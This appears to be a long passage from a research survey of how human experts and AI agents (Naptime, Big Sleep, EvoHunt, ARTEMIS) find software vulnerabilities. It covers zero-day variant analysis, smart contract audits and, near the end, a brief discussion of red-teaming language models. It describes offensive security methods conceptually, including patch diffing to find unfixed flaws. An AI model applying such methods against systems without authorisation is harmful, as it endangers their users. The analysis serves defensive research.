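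A sceptic might also object that a team with 1,000 programs to choose from will obviously find more bugs than a team with two. Nosco and colleagues agree, and reply that real hackers also have many programs to choose from. This answers the objection if the aim is to find as many bugs as possible, but their own formula for choosing a target also includes the value of success. They define the expected profit as *P* = (*L* × *V*) − (*T* × *S*), where *L* is the likelihood of success, *V* its value, *T* the time and *S* the skill required. Breadth raises *L* and lowers *T* and *S*, but counting bugs leaves out *V*. The two programs in the depth condition were probably among the most valuable to an attacker, because they run on the router by default and anyone on the network can send them data.

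Searching broadly did find more dangerous types of bug, including ones that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which neither team found when searching in depth. But a dangerous bug in a program that few people install may matter less than a mild one in a program that every router runs. A router's owner who wants to know whether an intruder could get past its login program still needs someone to study that program. The investigators led the teams and expected the broad search to do better, although they say they tried not to let this affect their guidance.

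The beginners benefited most clearly from working in breadth. When working in depth, they contributed useful internet research early on, then ran out of tasks they could do. All twelve participants said breadth was easier for a novice to contribute to. They also reported less frustration and doubt with it, although they felt less like part of a team. Everyone said they had learned something, but the change in their scores on skill tests taken before, between and after the two weeks was not quite significant (p = 0.0202, against a threshold of 0.02).

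This is consistent with penetration testers saying that they knew from experience where to look. Those testers had one client and about a week, so it was crucial to choose the right page to test. A team that can leave a fuzzer running on dozens of programs has less need to choose well. Its beginners can do useful work without an expert's judgement, at least on bugs that a fuzzer can detect.

### Years, kinds of bug and practice

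The interviewees relied on experience, but years of experience made no measurable difference to the success of Edmundson's reviewers or Ivory's freelancers, and had almost no correlation with the number of flaws that Correia's twelve security professionals found. "Experience" covers at least three things that can vary separately, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

Years worked are the easiest measure of experience to collect and the least informative, because a programmer can spend ten years building checkout pages without once looking for a vulnerability. Years do seem to matter at the very beginning, as with Sharma's smart contract developers, perhaps because newcomers are still learning how the code works.

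Practice at the particular task predicts success better. In *RE-Mind*, the people who reverse-engineered programs most often were more than seven times as fast as those who did so least. In the input-checking experiment by Braz and others, how often developers reviewed code also predicted whether they detected the flaw. These results don't prove that practice makes people better, since those who are good at reverse engineering probably enjoy it more and do it more often.

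When hackers say that experience helps them, they mostly mean the kinds of bug they have seen, and none of these experiments measured that properly. Correia's results gave only indirect evidence that this kind of experience helps. Ivory and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with the functions in each puzzle, and familiarity made no significant difference. But people can know a function without having seen it go wrong, and a programmer who has used one a hundred times without trouble may be especially confident that it is safe.

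A better experiment would ask each reviewer beforehand which types of flaw she had found in real code, then give her several programs containing both familiar and unfamiliar types. If she found the familiar ones more often, general ability couldn't explain the difference, because the same person would be reviewing both. But the familiar flaws might simply be easier to find, so the researchers would need to train reviewers on different types of flaw, or recruit people who already knew different types. For example, a web tester and a specialist in C programs could review the same set, and if familiarity helps, each should do better on the types she knows.

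Even that experiment would not test how people choose where to look in a large system, which most of the interviewees described. Sharma's developers worked on one short contract, and Ivory's freelancers saw a few lines at a time.

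## What past vulnerabilities show about where experts look

Records of past bugs give a rough picture of where people search, because each bug was found where somebody chose to look. The records cover only successful searches. People also use old bugs to guide new searches, because finding one flaw often leads to finding others.

### From one bug to the next

Suppose the online shop receives a report about the invoice flaw. Its security team first looks for the root cause, the mistake that makes the flaw possible. In this case, the function that fetches invoices never checks who is requesting them. The team then describes the mistake as a general pattern, in which a function accepts a record number from a customer and returns the record without checking whose it is. When the team searches the rest of the code for this pattern, it may find it in the functions that fetch delivery addresses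 and labels for returned goods. Finally, the team checks the repair. If a programmer has added a check only to the invoice page, customers may still be able to get anyone's invoice through the shop's phone app.

Security researchers call the search for flaws similar to a known one variant analysis. Stone (2022), who worked at Project Zero, a Google team that studies vulnerabilities in widely used software, says it can include looking for the same pattern elsewhere, auditing the faulty component more thoroughly, and working out why fuzzers missed the bug and changing them.

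All of this depends on getting the root cause right. If the shop's team decides the root cause was guessable invoice numbers, it will replace them with long random ones and look for other guessable numbers. It will miss every function that gives a record to anyone who got the number some other way.

A good description of a bug's root cause often includes a developer's mistaken assumption, in this case that customers reach invoices only through their own account page. An expert who remembers the bug this way learns both a pattern in code and the mistaken belief that produces it. So drawing on past bugs and reconstructing developers' assumptions overlap more than they first appear to.

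### How often attackers reuse old bugs

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Since 2019, Google has studied the zero-days that attackers were caught using and compared them with bugs that were already public. The first count below comes from Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), and the last comes from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

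| Period | Known zero-days | Variants of earlier public bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 resembled zero-days that attackers had already used in 2020 or 2021. Vendors had released fixes for those earlier attacks, but the fixes were incomplete. Google calls a fix correct if it stops all exploitation of the bug, and comprehensive if it is in place everywhere the bug occurs. Vendors often block only the route that the reported attack took.

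Internet Explorer provides the clearest case of attackers working from an old bug. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers used four flaws of the same type in the browser's old JavaScript engine. The engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, failed to track some variables, so a program could keep using memory after the collector had freed it. Microsoft fixed the first case, and attackers found an untracked variable somewhere else. Microsoft's next fix didn't stop the attack that had prompted it. Google attributed all four attacks to one group, which exploited the flaws the same way each time, so unrelated people are unlikely to have stumbled on similar bugs.

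A subtler mistake occurred in Freetype, a library that displays fonts. In 2014, a Project Zero researcher reported that Freetype could set aside too little memory for an image embedded in a font. The developers added a check that rejected very large images, but it ran after Freetype had converted the image's width and height to a smaller number format, which cuts off large values. An enormous image could therefore pass the check, and attackers exploited this in 2020. The developers then moved the check before the conversion. They had apparently assumed that the check used the original dimensions from the file. Someone comparing the 2014 fix with the bug's root cause could have questioned that assumption.

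The overall shares are weaker evidence about how attackers search. A new bug's resemblance to an old one doesn't show that the attacker started from the old one, since a fuzzer might have found the new one. Stone also doubts that anyone used one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox bug, because nobody had managed to trigger it without shutting down the program. Google gives several possible reasons for the rise after 2020, including worse fixes, more interest from attackers, and analysts getting better at recognising variants.

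The totals also change. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023, and between 60 and 100 for every year since 2021. Google must therefore have raised its count for 2022 well above 41, perhaps because old attacks came to light or because it now counts differently. The 41% share may not hold for the larger set or for more recent years.

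Google has noticed more cases in which people working separately find the same bug. One explanation is that they read the same published research and get similar ideas from it. Popular software has also become so complicated that learning a new part of it takes a long time, which gives specialists a reason to stay with the parts they know. But duplicate discoveries would also become more common if there were fewer exploitable bugs left, and Google can't measure how often they happen.

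### Public catalogues and private lists

The best-known shared list is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Its entries are general enough to apply to any program. The shop's auditor can learn from one that systems sometimes let users reach other people's records by changing a number, but not which of the shop's hundreds of functions to open first. Published bug reports are more specific, since each describes one flaw in one program. Reading them seems to have helped the hacker in Votipka's study who had spent a summer finding nothing.

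An expert's private list can include things that public sources leave out, such as the clue that gave a bug away, a check that a certain client's programmers keep forgetting, or harmless code that looks suspicious. One reverse engineer in Votipka's study knew that his decompiler sometimes shows endless loops that aren't there. Bug reports don't cover code that turned out to be fine, so a beginner who learns only from public sources will know what flaws look like but may waste days on false leads.

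Researchers know little about private lists because experts guard them. Public lists may reflect which flaws are famous rather than which are common. To find out which are common, researchers need records from people who were paid to report everything they found.

### What auditors found in 23 smart contract audits

*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce et al., 2019) examined 23 audits by the security firm Trail of Bits. The audits involved 24 auditors, took between one and twelve person-weeks each, and reported 246 flaws. The researchers recorded how severe each flaw was and how hard it was to exploit, then judged whether an automated tool could plausibly have caught it.

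| Type of tool | Of all 246 findings | Of the 27 severe findings that were easy to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic testing, which runs the contract to try to break a stated rule | 91 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| Static analysis | 65 (26%) | 9 (33%) |
| At least one of the two | 126 (51%) | 21 (78%) |

These are estimates of what a skilled person could have done with good tools and a tolerance for false alarms. In practice, the auditors used tools in 21 of the 23 audits but credited them with only four findings. As far as Groce and colleagues could tell, people found all 27 of the worst flaws by hand.

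Dynamic testing isn't fully automatic either, because someone has to write any rule that isn't standard across many contracts. The 63% is therefore closer to the share of the worst flaws that break a rule someone could have written down. This is a good reason to use invariants, and Groce and colleagues add that working out which invariants should hold is often enough to alert a person to a flaw. But the figure doesn't show that the auditors found these flaws by using invariants.

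Other flaws needed a person because there was no correct rule to test against. In some contracts, the code did what its developers intended, but the intention was a mistake. If the online shop deliberately refunds the current price and hasn't realised that customers can profit after a price rise, a test based on the shop's own rules will pass. Groce and colleagues think that having another expert look at the design may be the only way to find such errors. They also judged that tools could not find most leaks of private information or badly chosen financial settings. Overall, they judged that 35% of the high-severity findings were unlikely to be caught by tools, even if the tools available in 2019 improved considerably.

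The most common problem by far was data validation, in which a contract accepts input without checking it properly. It accounted for 36% of the findings, followed by access controls with 10%. Re-entrancy, the much-discussed flaw that Sharma's experienced developer spotted, accounted for about 2%, and none of those cases was both severe and easy to exploit. Yet Groce and colleagues cite research by Perez and Livshits in which re-entrancy made up more than 65% of actual attacks. Both figures can be right, because companies that pay for an audit have probably heard of re-entrancy and static tools detect it well, so their programmers may remove it before the auditors arrive. If so, an auditor who searches mainly for re-entrancy is looking for the flaw her client is most likely to have fixed already.

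Auditors did look for known flaws, though. Nine of the findings concerned one already documented problem with the order of operations in ERC20, the common standard for tokens on Ethereum. These are probably the clearest sign in the data that some auditors were working from past bugs.

The audits also provide a little evidence about developers' assumptions. Auditors found an average of 11.1 flaws in the fourteen projects with extensive unit tests, which are small automatic checks that programmers write for their own code, and 11 in the three projects with weak tests. Programmers write tests for the situations they have thought of, so their tests are likely to miss whatever they took for granted. But the audits differed in length and in how finished the code was, and Groce and colleagues couldn't assess how good the tests were.

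All of these audits came from Trail of Bits, so an independent team repeated the analysis on 393 findings published by two other companies, ChainSecurity and ConsenSys Diligence. The team judged that tools could have caught 51% and 52% of those companies' findings, almost the same share as for Trail of Bits.

### Ten programs and one specification

An auditor usually has to work out what a program is meant to do from the program itself. In autumn 2025, before an upgrade called Fusaka, the Ethereum Foundation ran a 28-day contest that also gave outside auditors a written design, along with ten programs that were supposed to follow it. Ethereum runs on several programs that different teams wrote independently from one public specification. If one of them departs from the specification, the network can split into groups that disagree about its records.

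*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) analyses the results for the ten programs, which were written in six languages. The judges accepted 15 flaws: five of high severity, two medium and eight low. The paper's introduction mentions 366 auditors, but its experiment section gives 366 as the number of submissions. Sherlock, the company that ran the contest, counts more than 510 participants and four high-severity flaws. The number of participants is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly in the hundreds.

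Kamba and colleagues describe all 15 flaws as recognisable local code defects, meaning mistakes that someone can see in one part of the code, but they also conclude that detecting every one required the specification. This suggests that auditors could not have found them by pattern alone. For example, one program chose the next participant to propose a block using a method that had been right before the upgrade, but the new specification had changed the method. In another case, two values were each valid, but the specification required them to be equal.

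These two descriptions are compatible if the first is about how a flaw looks once someone has pointed it out. The outdated method sits in one function, but only someone who knows the new rule can see the error. A reader of the bug report could easily and wrongly assume that careful reading alone would have revealed the flaw.

Auditors with ten programs that implement the same specification might also compare them and investigate the odd one out, as Wei recommends. This can mislead them, as one rule in the contest shows. The specification includes an official schedule for certain settings that change when an upgrade takes effect. Three of the programs used their own default values instead, while a fourth read the schedule correctly. An auditor comparing only those four would have suspected the correct one.

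Kamba and colleagues also report four bugs that appeared in none of the contest's accepted findings and that the developers have since fixed. The most serious was in a cryptographic library that checks a batch of proofs together. The specification requires the library to remove duplicates from a list before calculating a value from it, but the library used the original list. Both lists had an acceptable type and length, so the line looked normal, but the mistake undermined the mathematics behind the check.

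The accepted findings also depended on the design, according to the researchers' own classification, so many entrants must have known the specification well. This weakens the conclusion that people miss such flaws because they hunt by pattern. The researchers also have an interest in that conclusion, because they built an AI tool that derives rules from specifications. They entered an earlier version in the contest and came sixth. In the later experiment, the tool had plenty of computing power, while the human entrants had been short of time. Even with the specification, the tool found only 8 of the 15 flaws using rules it had written itself. People had to write rules for the other seven, mostly about cryptography and about how the network's state should change over time. The judges had already settled the results by then, so the people writing those rules could have known what to look for.

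Patterns are probably more useful for finding some types of flaw than others. Using memory after freeing it is wrong in any program, so an expert who has seen it in one browser can look for it in another without knowing much about what either is for. Charrier and colleagues attribute about 35% of the zero-days of 2025 to memory errors like this. By contrast, refunding an item at list price is wrong only if the shop didn't mean to do it. Charrier and colleagues explain that design flaws are hard for a software maker to detect because the software behaves as its designers planned.

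Some attackers seem to value knowledge of the design too. Charrier and colleagues think intruders who broke into technology companies in 2025 may use the intellectual property they took, possibly including source code and internal development documents, to find new zero-days in the companies' products.

### What the records leave out

Google can count only the zero-days that someone has caught. Attacks that need no action from the victim are especially hard to catch, because they often leave nothing visible and may be over before the phone shows an incoming message. Nobody publicly reported one in 2022, although Google knew that several attackers were using them. Charrier and colleagues expect their figure for network equipment to be too low, since most of it can't run the security software that would detect an attack. If attackers have moved to places that defenders can't watch, the records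 will reflect their old targets rather than their current ones.

Contest records have the same gap. Hundreds of people searched the Fusaka code, yet *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists a bug that affected Prysm, one of the ten programs, on the live network. People's tools also limit what they find. Groce and colleagues suspect that the 246 flaws they studied underrepresent bugs that are hard to find by reasoning, because fuzzers for smart contracts were still immature when most of the audits took place.

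Rewards also influence the search. In the Fusaka contest, the total prize was $50,000 if the worst valid flaw was of low severity, $500,000 if it was high and $2 million if it was critical. Reports in the first week counted double. Entrants therefore had good reason to begin with flaws that could bring down the whole network and were quick to check. The judges also reserved medium and high severity for flaws that affected the whole network, so a serious problem confined to one program could be among the 85 findings Sherlock lists as informational. The 15 flaws show what was worth reporting under those rules, which may differ from what the auditors noticed.

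Finally, people who report bugs rarely explain how they came to look in the right place. They write to help a developer reproduce and fix the flaw, and the developer doesn't need to know whether they remembered an old bug, doubted an assumption or checked an invariant. Groce and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the findings had begun with a tool's warning, because auditors seldom mentioned it in their reports. This is presumably why Fang had to survey the people behind published reports to learn what methods they had used.

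## AI systems that search for software vulnerabilities with an expert's method

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run programs and choose its next step from the results. Because an agent remembers nothing of an earlier attempt, a researcher can have it search the same program for flaws with a written method and then without it, an experiment that wouldn't work with a person. The researcher also gets a log that includes the failed guesses, which bug reports leave out. If written instructions make an agent much better at finding flaws, then people can write down at least that part of an expert's skill.

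### A researcher's tools for a model

Google's Project Zero began building Naptime, an AI system that searches for software vulnerabilities, in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) modelled its tools on those a human researcher uses. A code browser shows the model any function and every place that refers to it, a debugger lets it pause the running program, and a Python interpreter lets it do calculations. When the model reports success, a separate program checks whether the target crashed. The model reads some code, forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, much like the reverse engineers Votipka observed.

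Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses in one attempt, but found this very inefficient. They therefore run many independent attempts, each with its own hypothesis. Unlike Weissman's teams, Naptime doesn't rank hypotheses beforehand, and makes up for this with repeated attempts.

They tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small artificial programs from Meta, each containing a memory error. Meta's version of the test showed a model the whole program and demanded an answer with no reasoning. A score of 1 means that the model solved everything. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, with an easy unintended solution removed from the memory corruption test:

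| Test | Answer only, 1 attempt | Answer only, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand report an improvement of up to 20 times, comparing Naptime's score of 1.00 with the 0.05 that Meta had published for a single attempt. When the model gets 20 attempts both with and without Naptime, the improvement is fivefold on buffer overflows and less than twofold on memory corruption. On memory corruption, a single attempt with Naptime did hardly better than a single answer without tools, so the tools helped mostly when the model could also try many times.

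The comparison can't show that the human workflow caused the improvement, because Naptime also let the model reason before answering. Glazunov and Brand say that a human workflow may not be the best one for a model. They add that these exercises always contain a bug and an obvious way to reach it, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

### Big Sleep and the old fix

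Project Zero and Google DeepMind then developed Naptime into Big Sleep, and narrowed the search by giving the agent a past fix and having it look for similar bugs. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that they started with this approach, called variant analysis, partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that vendors had already fixed, so fuzzers were evidently missing them. A past fix also makes the search less open-ended, because it starts from a specific theory that there was a bug here and there is probably another like it.

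The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and discarded the trivial ones. They gave the agent each of the others, along with the programmer's description, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. In one attempt, the agent found a flaw in a function that reads a column number. The number is normally zero or more, but SQLite also uses −1 as a special value. The function didn't allow for −1, so it could write outside its allotted memory. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release.

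All three claims about experts fit this discovery, as they fit the invoice flaw. The agent started from a past change. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption about column numbers. The function also checked that a number calculated from the column lay between 0 and 2, and the agent's test made that check fail. Released versions of SQLite leave the check out. But the flaw was only loosely related to the past change, and Project Zero doesn't report a run without a starting point, so it is hard to say how much the change contributed.

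The log shows that before the crash, the agent had only a vague hypothesis about the incorrect handling of conditions in a query. After the crash, it explained the flaw exactly and wrote a clean test for it. A human expert interviewed a month after a similar discovery would probably give the exact explanation and leave out the earlier, vague hypothesis.

The agent's knowledge of SQLite also seemed greater than the team's, an advantage few auditors have, and it often used a suitable built-in feature without looking it up. Project Zero did not find the same flaw in 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

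The idea of starting from old bugs has since spread. In a newsletter for security testers, PentesterLab (2026) describes a tool that turns a project's past vulnerabilities and fixes into background material for an agent, and says agents currently lack this kind of context. Attackers can use fixes more directly. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic explain that comparing a program before and after an update reveals the flaw it repaired, and that many machines will not have installed the update yet.

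### Playbooks that agents wrote for themselves

Naptime's builders supplied its method. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could work one out from experience. Their system, EvoHunt, starts with an empty document called a playbook. One agent audits a batch of projects with known flaws, an evaluator compares its reports with those flaws, and a third agent edits the playbook to address the failures. EvoHunt then tests the old and new versions on the next batch and bases further edits on whichever performs better. The model and its tools stay the same, so any improvement must come from the playbook or from luck.

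The agents learned from 813 serious vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025. Wang and colleagues then tested them on 371 published between January and April 2026. An agent scored only for finding the flaw in the published report, not for finding other genuine flaws. They ran the learning process once with GPT-5.4 and once with GLM-5.1, a model whose weights are public, then gave both playbooks to two smaller Qwen models along with a short supplement adapted to each. The table shows how many of the 371 flaws each model found and, in brackets, how many it also proved with a working exploit, which demonstrates the harm in an isolated copy of the software.

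| Model | No playbook | GPT-5.4's playbook | GLM-5.1's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 (4) | 23 (23) | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 (18) | not tested | 42 (31) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 (8) | 19 (17) | 24 (15) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 (4) | 7 (3) | 17 (7) |

The playbook raised the GPT agent's working exploits from 4 to 23 in 371 cases. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* accurately describes this as a sixfold increase, but the agent still missed about 94% of the target flaws. GLM-5.1 started from a much higher level and found only six more flaws with its playbook, 42 instead of 36. Its playbook mostly helped it prove what it found. Without the playbook, 18 of its 36 matches rested on reading the code alone, compared with 3 of 42 with it.

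The headline comparison also does not isolate the effect of the playbook. GLM-5.1 with its playbook found 42 of the flaws and Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial product, found 34, but the two differed in model, tools and workflow. Nobody has compared the playbooks with one written by a human expert for the same agent. Ziyue Wang told Help Net Security that this is difficult because many of the best expert workflows are proprietary.

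The two playbooks developed differently. GPT-5.4's playbook tells the agent to keep three to six parts of the program under consideration, drop the less promising ones and report only what it can demonstrate. Two human reviewers checked each of 25 reports that hadn't matched a target flaw and found no false alarms, compared with 29% without the playbook. If the true rate were one in ten, a sample of 25 would still contain no false alarms about 7% of the time. GLM-5.1's playbook tells the agent more than thirty times to list everything or keep looking, and about 45% of its sampled reports were false alarms.

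Tests on the smaller Qwen models show which of these instructions can pass from one agent to another. The weakest model gained little from GPT-5.4's playbook and much more from GLM-5.1's. Wang and colleagues explain that the GPT playbook relies on judgement, such as knowing which parts of a program to abandon, while the GLM playbook spells out each step. The weak model could follow an order to check everything, but apparently couldn't follow advice to drop whatever looked unpromising, because the advice didn't include a way to recognise it. The manuals for human auditors also leave this out.

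Wang and colleagues conclude that the playbooks are mainly procedures and not just growing lists of flaws, because almost every accepted edit changed both the workflow and the knowledge of vulnerabilities. But when an edit changes both, we can't tell which change helped. More than four-fifths of the lines in each playbook are knowledge about types of flaw, and some of that is the kind of thing experts keep in private lists. For each type, the GPT playbook lists code that looks vulnerable but isn't. Testing the workflow alone and the knowledge alone would have tested the claim about past bugs fairly directly.

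Other uncertainties affect the size of the gains. Each playbook comes from a single run of the process. GPT-5.4 judged all the results, including its own, although people checked the judgements for consistency. GLM-5.1's training data extends into January 2026, so it may have seen a few of the answers. In roughly 2% to 7% of cases, an agent with a playbook missed a flaw it had found without one. Wang and colleagues suspect the playbook steered the search away from simple bugs. Some of these misses could also be ordinary variation between runs, since an agent that searches the same code twice rarely finds the same set of flaws.

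### When instructions get in the way

Some practitioners think long instructions do more harm than good. In *Needle in the haystack*, devansh describes finding more than thirty vulnerabilities in about two months with language models and no manual review. He lists bloated instruction files, too many background documents and planning every step in advance among the fastest ways to miss important bugs. A model's reliability drops as its input grows, and a security flaw is often one subtle broken invariant among thousands of correct lines.

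devansh's own method is short. It begins with the project's past vulnerabilities, from which the model drafts a brief threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can already do and what they must never be able to do. The model then examines one part of the program at a time. In Parse Server, a toolkit for building the server side of apps, past reports showed incomplete permission checks. The documentation promised that one type of key could read everything but change nothing. The model listed the functions that checked for the powerful key without checking whether it was the read-only kind, and three vulnerabilities came from that one mistake. The promise about the key is an invariant, and the old reports suggested which invariant to check.

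This is one person's experience, and devansh didn't run the same searches with long instructions for comparison. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They searched a real program, whose flaws nobody had published, using a tool that picks out suspicious files by simple pattern matching and then sends an agent to investigate them. Dowd and colleagues call this strategy candidate points. Four models worked in three setups: a minimal request to look for vulnerabilities, a fuller prompt that included a table of vulnerability types and advice on false alarms, and the fuller prompt plus a map of how the functions connect and where outside data can flow. The figures are the number of confirmed security flaws, averaged over two runs.

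| Model | Minimal prompt | Fuller prompt | Fuller prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Expert advice helped all four models, but the extra material helped only the weakest. This supports a moderate version of devansh's view. However, GLM-5.1's runs cost about $71 each with the fuller prompt and $13 with the minimal one, so the advice may have helped as much by making the model search longer as by making it search better. The results also rest on only two runs, and one model's count could change by a third between runs.

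*AgenticVulHunter* (2026) compares two ways of giving the same small model security knowledge. One supplies about 38,600 lines covering 944 types of weakness. The other, which did better, has the agent study the code first and then look up only what is relevant. This suggests that a long playbook can still work when the agent reads only the parts it needs. EvoHunt's agents also start with a main document and open the guides to particular flaws when they need them, much as an expert recalls an old bug on seeing similar code.

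Written knowledge seems to matter most when a flaw is unusual. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) reports that a small model with a growing store of notes on smart contract flaws averaged an F1 score of 71%, against 52% for the much larger GPT-5.2 unaided. F1 combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws found. On precision errors, such as faulty rounding, the system with notes scored 50%, and all but one of the other methods scored zero.

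In another pilot, *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) gave agents versions of projects from before a known vulnerability entered the code and asked them to write rules that would catch future mistakes. The rules flagged 10 of 19 vulnerabilities when a programmer introduced them, including one caught by rules written for other projects. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

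### Agents beside professionals

Most of these experiments compare agents with other agents, but *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) also compares them with people. In this Stanford-led trial, ten professionals and several agents tested a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, which can start many sub-agents at once, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

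Tools had a lot to do with what each side missed. Most of the professionals found a serious flaw that required working through a graphical screen, and ARTEMIS missed it because it handles such screens badly. No professional found a flaw in an old server whose page modern browsers refused to open, while ARTEMIS got in from a command line. Neither case is much evidence of who reasons better about developers. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. The professionals spent about ten hours on a network that a client would normally give them a week or more to test, and such a short test favours whoever can examine many machines at once.

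Contests also allow comparisons between AI systems and people, such as the Ethereum contest in which an AI tool came sixth. The agent in *CyberEvolver* (2026) solved a web security exercise that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, but it needed three rounds of rewriting its own method after failures. Contest teams divide their time among many exercises and may never have tried that one seriously.

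When people work together with agents, the result also depends on the people's judgement. *You are the Blackboard* (Traxler, 2025) describes a couple of weeks spent on twenty open-source targets from a hacking contest. A static analysis tool produced the leads, and two models traced each one back to see whether an outsider could influence it. One model dismissed leads too readily, the other saw possible danger in everything, and Traxler had to argue with both. She didn't achieve the contest's goal but found several flaws that nobody had reported, partly by following the second model's digressions. Neither model reliably judged when to stop, so that still depended on her expertise.

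### Method or volume

By 2026, AI agents were finding unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for years. devansh summarises a collaboration in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in about two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic gave the model almost no written guidance on method. Penligent, a security vendor, cites work in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system since 1998.

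AI agents can find vulnerabilities without source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that a specialised agent found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows components this way, earning $203,000 in bounties. General-purpose agents were nearly as good at finding flaws but struggled to prove them until the researchers gave them the specialised agent's debugging tools. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents asked to reproduce known browser bugs also found two new ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine by accident.

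Testing a running website without its code seems harder. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that its white-box approach found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but it describes a "methodology gap" in black-box work, where a model has to stay logged in, interpret responses and carry a test through many steps.

These totals don't show that an agent searches the way an expert does. Anthropic's model scanned about 6,000 of Firefox's files in two weeks, more than any human auditor would read in that time. Penligent quotes the security researcher Niels Provos, who calls vulnerability discovery "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem" and says he got similar results from cheaper models by organising their work. If he is right, much of the success comes from dividing up a large search and checking the results.

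Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures support the importance of running many searches. They ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each and confirmed 265 security flaws in one program. The best combination found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one model. Two runs by the same model sometimes had only about a third of their combined flaws in common. All 48 runs missed another 65 known bugs, some of them security flaws and some ordinary errors. A company that wants its flaws fixed should therefore run several models several times, whatever method each one uses.

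Repeated attempts help less, though, when there is one particular flaw to find. In *CyberEvolver*'s benchmarks, the starting agent's success rate rose by only 1.4% between four and sixteen attempts. When the system rewrote the agent's method after each failure, it did 13.6% better than those sixteen attempts. Repeated attempts can still work well on a large program, because it contains hundreds of flaws and a fresh attempt may stumble on a different one, whereas an exercise has a single answer that a poor method may never reach. This difference resembles pacibsp's distinction between a code audit and vulnerability research.

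Agents may also take over work that used to limit how widely people could search. PentesterLab says that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, built a fuzzing setup for the compression library zlib in a day, and thinks this would otherwise take a specialist weeks. If agents can set up fuzzers this quickly for a broad search like the one Nosco and colleagues ran, a team can test far more programs without getting better at choosing which ones to test.

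Researchers could measure an agent's method more directly by counting flaws per hypothesis tested, as Weissman's figures do for human teams. Agent studies usually report flaws per run or per dollar, and their false-alarm rates cover only the reports that survived the agent's own review. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that their models had discarded about a tenth of the genuine flaws they found during this kind of review, which a count of final reports would miss.

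## What a language model has in place of assumptions and invariants

The AI agents in these experiments searched programs that people had written line by line. Companies train language models instead of writing them this way, and researchers disagree about how useful an auditor's skills are for testing these models.

### Arguments for and against auditing a model like a program

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treats AI as software. According to CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, red-teaming a model is part of the testing and evaluation that engineers have used for more than four decades to make software safer, and AI evaluators should build on that work instead of starting over.

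Sinha and colleagues add that security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, which were all once unfamiliar. They also argue that, in engineering, parts that are each safe can be unsafe in combination, and a secure system can contain insecure parts if there are proper controls around them. A test of the model alone may therefore miss a danger that arises only when the model can reach the payment system, or raise alarm about a weakness that the payment system would block. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an evaluator treats one part of a system as enough to judge the whole.

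By contrast, *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates traditional security red-teaming from prompt-based red-teaming, in which people send a model messages designed to provoke bad behaviour. CSET considers both important but says that they need different expertise and test environments, and that neither can replace the other. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want AI testers to learn from security, but concede that its methods may not transfer because AI systems behave probabilistically and are bound up with the people who use them.

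Sinha and colleagues argue that security testers should learn new techniques because models differ from other software. Whether an auditor's existing skills work on a model is a narrower question, and the answer differs for assumptions, invariants and past bugs.

### Whose assumptions

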